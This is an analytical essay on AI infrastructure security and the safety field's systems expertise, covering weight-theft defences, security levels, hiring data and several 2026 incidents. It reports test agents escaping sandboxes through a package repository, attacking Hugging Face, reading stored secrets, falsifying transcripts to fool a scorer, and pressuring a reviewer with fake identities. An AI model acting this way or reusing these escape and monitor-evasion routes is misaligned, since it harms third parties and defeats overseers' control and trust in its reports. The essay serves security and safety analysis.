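The verification server scores how plausible each token is, given the seed and ordinary rounding differences. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, about 0.1% of honestly produced tokens got the worst possible score. If the checker accepted these as free choices, they could carry 0.018 bits per token on average (0.1% of 17.6 bits), nearly as much as all the open positions together. So the paper adds a test of whether the token was among the model's top few choices before the random pick. A token from the top eight can carry at most three bits.

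The experiments used 500 prompts from real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens, on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the Qwen model, the method kept the data an adversary could send below 0.5% of the maximum, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. With 1 TB of outgoing text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 5 GB a day in the table is 0.5% of that traffic.

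This is an upper limit on leakage, and a real attacker would probably recover less. The limit may be different for the largest models, or for agents whose contexts run to hundreds of pages. The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

False alarms would matter to whoever runs the system. The paper gives their rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻²% in another. For a billion checked tokens, the first rate means up to ten million false flags and the second means 100,000. The paper leaves the company's security team to decide how to combine flags into an alarm worth investigating.

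The guarantee also rests on several trust assumptions:

- The answers are the only way out. Nobody carries off a disk, copies the weights through a developer's laptop or signals through the timing of messages.
- The verification server and its code are honest.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- The adversary can't predict or influence which messages get checked.
- Every outgoing answer belongs to a recorded prompt.

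Someone who has run servers would want to test these infrastructure claims together. An intruder with an administrator account that can reach both the inference server and the log would break two protections at once. Rinberg and colleagues call protecting the verification server from the same intruder a core challenge, and suggest giving it separate software or isolating it almost completely from the network. Configuration drift is also a problem, because the check compares the live service with a reference copy. If an engineer updates one and forgets the other, honest answers may start to look suspicious. The paper describes detecting such faults as a benefit, and it is, but a team used to harmless alarms may be slow to react to a real one.

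The paper is some evidence against the charge that AI safety researchers lack systems background. Three of its five authors took part in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and a fourth came from Anthropic. They state what the defence assumes about servers clearly enough for an operator to check it.

The same replay could help verify how computing power is used, since it tests whether a recorded answer came from the model a company says it ran. It can't show what the company did on chips whose work wasn't logged. To verify an agreement to limit training, an inspector would still need a reliable count of the chips and some way to account for their computing time.

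### How well do companies protect their weights?

An upload limit closes one route. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues tried to cover all of them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. The report defines five security levels (SL) by whom a company could probably keep out:

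- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals looking for an easy target, who put in moderate effort or aren't after this company in particular.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, such as the intelligence services of major states.
- **SL5:** most of the operations to which those institutions give top priority.

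In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they needed SL5, because it was realistic to expect the top states to make them a priority. He roughly estimated that this would cost a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take five years.

The companies' security levels have since risen slightly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said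 they were "not even fully" at SL3.

Anthropic disputed the reviews because RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't see which controls exist or whether they work as described, but the missing information could count against the company as easily as for it. There is less to dispute about hostile states, because Faisal reports that Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 put state attackers with new chains of undiscovered flaws outside the scope of its safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer met that bar.

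A single number also hides uneven progress. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, including binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth, but it enforces the limit in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. If the limit is a network setting, its strength depends on who can change it. Both arrangements give the same 200 days on paper, but they could behave very differently after an intruder has stolen an administrator's password.

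*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that current best practice doesn't reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there.

### When the weights stay where they are

Weights are harder to steal because they are large, but a training method that took years of research may fit in a few pages, which would take less than a second to transfer under any cap. RAND has extended its security levels to such algorithmic insights, and judges them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation.

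A person can also misuse a model without having its weights. In 2026, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic closed the route the day it found out.

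An upload cap would not have helped, because the answers were ordinary text in normal amounts. Replaying them would have shown only that the right model had produced them correctly.

The same is true of a model that obtains access to its own company's servers. The weights are already there, along with chips and software for running them. Two machines with eight H100s each could hold the trillion-parameter model and have 280 GB left for caches. Those 16 chips would be 0.016% of the total in a company with 100,000. The model would not need to send its weights anywhere, so the time required to upload them would not help estimate the risk.

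The risk then depends on who can start a job, which accounts the model's agents can use, and whether anyone compares running jobs with approved ones. Binary allowlisting would stop unfamiliar programs, but the company's own serving software has to be on the list, so the company needs to control separately who can start it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies assess each internal model for risk, including its access to training and deployment systems. Someone would have to check that access on the live system.

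## How many people in AI safety have this background?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many AI safety researchers have run servers, defended a network or worked in an industry such as aviation. Even the size of the field is uncertain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of public information about hiring, lists a reliable headcount for 2026 among the things somebody should publish.

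For now, the claim that few AI safety researchers have a systems background has to rest on proxies. A survey asking alignment researchers a few questions about their operating experience would be better evidence than anything published so far, and it wouldn't be very hard to run. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, had answers from about 125 alignment researchers roughly a month after their company launched its survey.

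Most of the proxies need to be compared with the size of the field. In 2025, about 115 organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Many of the figures behind that total are guesses based on organisations' websites. The total leaves out people at universities and companies who work on safety without calling it that, and some entries are too low. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for instance, is listed with 10 technical staff, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. The number of technical staff had been growing by about a fifth every year, so the field is presumably larger now.

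### People who work on securing AI infrastructure

The closest thing to a count is an estimate by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a foundation that probably provides more than half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver selected a few neglected security problems and estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on them with existential risk in mind. Because many did this work part-time, Chaver put the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60. Chaver listed the organisations involved and guessed how many people at each had contributed to a relevant project.

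| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting models from sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Verifying how computing power is used | 20–30 |
| Using AI workers inside a company without trusting them | 5–15 |
| Controlling who may use a model | 2–10 |
| Preventing and detecting unsanctioned deployments | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150, with a midpoint of about 120. Unsanctioned deployment, in the last row, depends on infrastructure about as heavily as any scenario in AI safety, but Chaver could find at most five people working on it. By the same method, Chaver counted 150 to 200 people working on watermarks and other ways to establish where digital content came from.

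Forty to 60 full-time equivalents are 3.6% to 5.5% of a field of 1,100. Chaver counted people by what they work on, not by what they did before, so this is not the share of safety researchers with a systems background. The count can include a policy researcher who writes about protecting weights but has never run a server, and omit a former cloud engineer who now studies the insides of neural networks. The first kind of error would make the percentage too high as an estimate of that share and the second would make it too low, and nobody knows which is larger.

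Chaver also called the investigation relatively shallow and warned that it probably missed work that isn't public. That matters most for the last row, because a company that monitors its own clusters for unapproved jobs has good reasons not to disclose how it does so.

Chaver's list of scarce skills is more useful here than the headcount. According to Chaver, the work most lacks mid-career security engineers from AI companies, national security or hyperscalers (firms that run very large cloud services), and people with deep experience of machine learning infrastructure and hardware. It also lacks people who can write technical standards. Apart from the standards writers, these are roughly the people the critics say are missing. Chaver was recruiting and so had a reason to stress the shortage, but a funder that reads a large share of the field's grant applications is well placed to notice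 one.

Other employers seem less concerned about a shortage of systems engineers. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Systems engineers may be missing from this list because they are easy enough to hire, or because directors who have never worked with one may not know what their organisations lack.

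### What employers ask for

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours runs a job board that tags each posting with the main skills it calls for. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Of these, 43% had the tag for research, 21% for software engineering and 19% for information security. The "operations" tag also appeared on 19%, but it refers to contracts, payroll and hiring, not running servers.

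The averages combine employers with very different requirements. Six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, asked for information security in 49% of their 645 postings, software engineering in 39% and research in 37%. These companies placed 18% of all the postings and 46% of those that asked for security skills. At 53 non-profits, the most common requests were for research (47%), policy (30%) and outreach (21%), and information security was not on the list of common skills. Governments fell in between, mostly because the UK AI Security Institute asked for software engineering in a third of its postings, compared with 12% at other public institutions.

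About 5% of all the postings covered both research and information security, roughly the combination you would want in someone writing a threat model about stolen weights.

Job postings are a weak guide to who already works in the field, because they show whom employers lack, and a team full of experienced engineers doesn't need to advertise for another. The board also omits some jobs and lists others twice. A security engineer at an AI company may work on protecting staff laptops and never see a threat model. The tags don't separate out inference serving or distributed systems, which are presumably counted under software engineering.

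BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, talked to more than ten hiring managers and put together a composite profile of the ideal engineer. This person can make good decisions about the architecture of complex systems, such as databases and large codebases, and has shipped software somewhere demanding, like a big technology company. So at least some safety organisations want people who have built serious systems. But BlueDot presented the profile as illustrative and didn't say how many managers had asked for such a person. It also mentioned an obstacle to hiring them: these organisations mostly have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at big technology companies.

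### What a survey of experts measured

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate their own familiarity with AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts. Everyone reported knowing at least a little about machine learning algorithms, and only 2% said they had no more than heard of logistic regression, a basic method for estimating the probability of an outcome. That share was 43% for empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples) and 41% for Markov random fields (a way of describing how many uncertain quantities depend on their neighbours). Safety researchers reported more familiarity than the other respondents with the safety concepts and slightly less with the machine learning concepts, especially the harder ones.

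The sample is too small for that last result to support the charge. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. By occupation, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were something else. These percentages exactly fit a total of 86 people, not 111, which would make eight of them safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores on the questions about beliefs are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's study.

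The survey's questions are also the wrong ones for measuring systems experience. Someone could know Markov random fields, a standard topic in statistics, thoroughly without ever having been on call for a production system, and an excellent operator of distributed systems might not know them at all. The survey therefore provides a little evidence about the old complaint that safety researchers don't write code, but almost none about whether they understand servers and networks.

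### Calls for engineers since 2019

People in the field have been asking for these skills for years. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser argued for careers in information security in 2019, and by 2021 safety teams were publicly asking for software engineers. Ladish and Heim made the case for security again in 2022 in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish had been a security engineer at a software company and had led security at a cryptocurrency firm before joining Anthropic. Heim had studied computer engineering and had never worked full-time in security.

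They described an AI project as a security engineer would see it. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The Linux kernel that the project's software runs on has more than 20 million lines of code. They also warned that anyone who worries about a code-writing model but thinks a Docker container (a common kind of software container) is enough to isolate it has failed to apply the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail.

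AI companies seem to have responded by hiring. Anthropic alone had 253 postings on the 80,000 Hours board, and about 115 of them called for information security skills. The resulting size of the companies' security teams isn't public. Training has changed more slowly. MATS had a track for compute infrastructure by summer 2026, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still found very few programmes that develop people for AI security.

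### How fellowships could filter out operators

Most technical researchers now enter the field through fellowships, in which a newcomer spends a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, about twice the field's workforce in 2025. Its author acknowledges having been around AI safety for four months and relying heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot.

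Not all of those fellows will stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but it is unusually prestigious, and other programmes' figures are hard to interpret. For example, BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role. Still, if only a quarter of the 2026 fellows found jobs in the field, they would add 500 to 600 people, or about half the 2025 workforce, so whatever the fellowships select for will soon be common among AI safety researchers.

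Fellowships could screen out operators without anyone intending to. Researchers can cite their papers when they apply, but an engineer who prevents an outage usually has nothing to cite. Mentors want someone who can help with the next experiment. Many fellows are also in their first years of work, too early to have spent a decade running systems.

MATS has published enough about its own admissions to test part of this argument. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, roughly 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. For its track in empirical research, a language model graded the applications, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

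0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution makes up 35% of the total, and is itself 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Software engineering is therefore 10.5% of the total, so going from zero to full marks in it adds as much as a 21-point rise, out of 100, in the research grade. MATS also multiplies the research grade by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the projects on offer, so an engineer who had published on databases might get less credit for that work.

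MATS chose these weights by judgement and then checked them against mentors' decisions. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculates the weights that would best have predicted mentors' choices among 480 applicants who had reached the last stage, 65 of whom at least one mentor had shortlisted. The weights were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering and zero for machine-learning engineering. Mentors thus seem to give software engineering somewhat more weight than it has in the official formula, but they give research nearly four times as much weight as software engineering.

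The fitted weights are only limited evidence. Given a randomly chosen shortlisted applicant and a randomly chosen rejected one, the fitted score ranks the shortlisted one higher 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the official score, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the people in the analysis had also already passed the official formula, although MATS let some low-scoring applicants reach the last stage by other routes. An operator with little research experience would usually have been screened out before any mentor saw the application, so the comparison probably understates how much research counts in the whole process.

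An applicant's publication record was among the most consistent signals across several years of admissions, and operators rarely have one. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows' work, so the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That is sensible for a research programme, but it means practical programming may count for less in future.

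According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, gave most weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors in control and oversight, which deal with using models that might misbehave, favoured software engineering and soft skills. Many of the scenarios about agents and servers come from control research, so selection may screen out people with a systems background least in the field where losing them would do the most damage.

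### Who vouches for whom

Hiring practices also make it harder for people with this background to enter AI safety. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate or a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew. Few senior researchers can supervise newcomers, so a bad hire takes up time that is in short supply. But an engineer who has spent fifteen years at a telephone company is unlikely to know anyone whose recommendation would count in AI safety.

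MATS's admissions data fit the idea that networks keep operators out, but the pattern could have other causes. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* divides referees by where they work. Of 296 applicants with a referee from "other industry", meaning outside AI, 13 (4.4%) made a mentor's shortlist, compared with 9.2% of applicants without such a referee. The most favourable kind of referee was one from an AI safety organisation. These are raw comparisons, and applicants with referees from other industries may have had less research experience. "Other industry" must also include many people without systems or infrastructure experience.

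More former fellows credit the programme with improving their skills than with giving them professional connections. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 cited improved skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Some recruiting has also moved beyond personal circles. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about the field's insularity objected that the picture was a few years out of date and said that BlueDot now advertises on LinkedIn.

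There is decent evidence that fellowships reward research skill far more than engineering skill, and weaker evidence that personal networks disadvantage outsiders. But nobody has published the share of applicants, or of those accepted, who had run large systems, so we can't tell whether selection keeps them out. If hardly any of them apply, changing the selection criteria would do little to increase their numbers.

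### Inside and outside the companies

A single percentage for the whole field would mix two groups in very different situations. One group, safety researchers at AI companies, is not large. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. The other group is people at non-profits, universities and government institutes, along with fellows and people who work alone.

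The managers MATS interviewed described research and production as separate jobs at AI companies. Researchers try out ideas, and engineers build the ones that work into the live product, where a change that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests must not also make it worse at writing code. The companies fill these production jobs largely from their existing engineers, who already know the systems. Safety researchers at these companies may therefore have no more systems experience than safety researchers elsewhere, but they have colleagues who run the clusters.

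Independent researchers have a harder time getting this experience. According to the same interviews, nobody can study this production work outside the leading AI companies, and it takes engineering skills that people usually build over years in industry. Employers complained that candidates couldn't find their way around a large production codebase. They suggested having fellows share a computing cluster and a big codebase for practice. This would teach some of what operators know, but probably not what happens when thousands of paying customers depend on the result.

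The claim that AI safety researchers lack this background is therefore most plausible for independent researchers. They mostly come through programmes that select for research and work at organisations that are too small to have much infrastructure and seldom advertise for security skills. There is little evidence either way about the backgrounds of company researchers, but they can ask a colleague when they need to check a detail, such as whether an inference server ever needs to open an outbound connection. An independent researcher has to find an engineer who knows, and confidentiality rules may keep that engineer from answering.

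## What did the test-environment failures of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents in their tests had acted against real people or companies on the internet. The tests measured hacking ability, so the testers had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks. The test environment was then almost the only thing keeping the agents from doing harm outside it.

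The OpenAI case is the largest and best documented. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs it from the company's records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its response to the incident. It therefore provides independent evidence about the agents, but outsiders' knowledge of the servers and the staff comes mostly from OpenAI.

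### From the first notes to the alarm

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They still had to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from a package repository, a server that stores software for other computers. The repository ran on Artifactory, a commercial product.

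The early signs came from training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get them through a repository, and left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the repository became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the repository to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

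On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the repository. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the repository and took it down late on 4 July.

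Engineers investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline and built a new one. It also withdrew the credential the agents had been sharing, blocked the flaw they had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new repository came online, agents reached the internet through it. By that evening they had a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main board by the end of 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found and posted working credentials that users of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, had left exposed in public. The next day, agents got a Hugging Face server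 to disclose secrets and then to run their commands. About 700 agents took part in the attack, running code on 41 of the company's production servers and copying four private code repositories. Around 95% of these agents ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

OpenAI didn't stop the attack, because it didn't know about it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, went silent at the same moment early on 12 July, and investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

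At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert about agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials, and took control of a machine underneath the repository. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in. A separate dispute arose over whether any model weights had also left OpenAI.

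### Ordinary faults

Several of the causes would be familiar to anyone who has run shared servers, whatever they think about AI.

Many research jobs shared one credential for the repository. This credential let the agents leave files there, so they could start their first message board without exploiting a flaw. If each job had had its own credential, responders could have seen more easily which runs were misusing the server and cut off only those.

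The repository also didn't isolate its users from one another. In a normal company this does no harm, since the users are colleagues and the server is meant for sharing. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but every agent could see traces of what agents in other sandboxes had downloaded. After the rebuild, the agents left messages in folder names, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install software.

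The most serious fault was that the sandboxes could reach the internet through the repository, although they couldn't open connections to it themselves. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the outside directly. OpenAI's block stopped that attempt, but the agent then went through the repository. Restricting where a sandbox can connect offers little protection if one of the permitted destinations has wider access.

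More faults of this kind were discovered on 19 July. The machine hosting the repository had a publicly known weakness in its operating system. Earlier agents had also left behind files containing what was needed to create a new administrator credential, and agents running a different model found and used them.

Better housekeeping might not have prevented everything. OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential and blocked the first flaw by 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the agents got out again through previously unreported flaws. Those flaws led to the internet only because the new repository still had a route there. An experienced operator would probably have worried more about that route than about any single flaw, since closing it doesn't require guessing which flaw an intruder will find.

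### What came from the models

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, though they didn't make them impossible on purpose. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget can only give up or look for a way around the task.

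These agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, both of which are useful in a product. Agents that could reason longer about a task were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased during training, especially when a tool was missing or broken, and that the probing sometimes earned a reward.

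This history made the rebuild of 6 July less effective than it would have been against a human intruder. Replacing a compromised server with a clean one is standard practice, and it did erase the old messages. But the internal model had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of starting another more obvious to it. Rebuilding the server did not change the model, and someone who knew servers well but not how models learn would have had little reason to consider what the model had already learned.

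Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. From then on, they worked mostly on fooling this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which is not what a human thief would have wanted. OpenAI had never built the transcript check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

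Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give other agents information about the scorer. Some looked for ways to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, all apparently small trials, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These may be different records, but an engineer reconstructing a run would need to know which one to trust.

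Cotra, a safety researcher who had spent years on such risks, had expected a much milder incident. Before the investigation, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled, and that the aim was to steal answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she said that even she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer. Surprises listed after a severe incident will mostly be underestimates, so they are weak evidence of researchers' usual errors. Most of what surprised her also concerned the models' behaviour. Someone who had run a package repository would have known that its users can see traces of one another, but probably wouldn't have predicted that hundreds of agents would use it to organise teams.

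The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found mistakes in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The main counts and the sequence of events seem fairly reliable because they rest on the stored messages and on searches of the transcripts, but the accounts of what individual agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

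### What people at OpenAI decided

The advice of 27 June looks bad now, but an alert about network scanning is easy to discount when it comes from a test of hacking skills, where some agents will scan networks to find targets. It was more unusual that agents who should have been working alone were exchanging messages. The responders had noticed this too, and it didn't change their advice.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board when its staff dealt with the outage more than a week later, nor did they see why communication between agents mattered. They seem to have treated the compromise as a server problem, so once the server was fixed, they had no obvious reason to keep the tests off.

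Leaving the cyber tests off a little longer would have been one of the least disruptive things OpenAI could have done differently. It would have delayed some measurements of a model the company didn't plan to release. Staff could have used the time to read what the agents had written to one another. Much of it was explicit about cheating, at least on the later board, so reading it might have been enough to change the decision to turn the tests back on.

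The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, OpenAI received a warning that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If that is accurate, someone at the company had the relevant knowledge, and the difficulty was getting people to act on it.

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if an alert pages them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It also says that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But when Anthropic tried a similar monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the most worrying one because it accepted the model's reasoning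 that its surroundings were a simulation.

### Why was there a connection at all?

OpenAI did not run its hacking tests on fully isolated machines. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack in July that the agents' access to a caching server was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading software. He said people or other agents outside the sandbox could have fetched the packages and put them in a location where the test agents had read-only access. He added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction.

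Keirstead's company is a vendor that stands to gain when businesses worry about controlling their agents, and he spoke before OpenAI published its full report. His suspicion that nobody was monitoring the environment, apart from recording what the models produced, was wrong, or at least too strong. A monitoring tool had detected the agents on 27 June, and people had looked into it and let the run continue.

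His criticism of the repository is stronger. OpenAI says the design balanced security against usefulness, based on the threat as the company understood it then. Some research jobs needed to install packages or browse, and an internal repository reduced direct contact with outside servers and made downloads more reliable. This design is reasonable for ordinary research, but it made less sense for agents that had their usual safeguards off and were tasked with breaking into software, because the repository was itself software they could attack.

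A read-only store would have slowed down a run with tens of thousands of agents, because agents can't always say in advance which packages they'll need and would have had to wait for a person to fetch each one. But this test had a fixed list of 898 tasks, so engineers could probably have prepared most of the packages beforehand. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment entirely, which supports Keirstead on this point.

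OpenAI has interests in the matter too. In its report, it emphasises that the attack was unprecedented and urges other organisations to use more AI, which it sells, in their defences. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company about the incident in the week the report came out. A company in that position would rather present the incident as an extraordinary attack than as an ordinary mistake. The record contains both, and the timetable at the end of OpenAI's report is detailed enough for readers to see the mistakes.

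### Different mistakes at Anthropic and UK AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. All four happened in tests built for Anthropic by Irregular, an outside security company formerly called Pattern Labs. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed the connection until Anthropic's review in July.

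In one test, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real website. Claude couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real company and broke into it. Internet standards reserve certain names, such as those ending in .test, so that people can invent addresses that don't belong to anyone real. In another test, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

UK AISI built its own test and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs used Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure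 the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the test | OpenAI | Irregular, an outside partner | UK AISI |
| Internet access | Blocked, except by way of the repository | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What agents did to get online | Exploited unknown flaws | Used an open connection | Used the access they had |
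| Other problems with the test | Many impossible tasks | No stated limits on where to look for the flag | Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution |
| How it came to light | A monitoring alert, 11 days after agents got out again in July | A review of old records, up to seven months later | General network monitoring, three days after the behaviour began |

Systems knowledge would have helped most in Anthropic's case. An engineer can check for an open connection in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the run starts. Anthropic says that it and Irregular should have validated the connections more carefully and watched the runs live. Irregular specialises in security, so the people involved presumably knew how to do this. The two companies shared responsibility for the environment, and each may have assumed that the other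 had checked.

At UK AISI, the sandbox held and the network worked as configured. The mistake was in how UK AISI judged the models. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier generations and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A network engineer reviewing the configuration would have found it as intended, and would have needed to know what the newest models might do to see a reason to object.

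### Was it the box or the model?

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so they had some excuse for treating real companies as part of the exercise. The company withdrew much of that excuse in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

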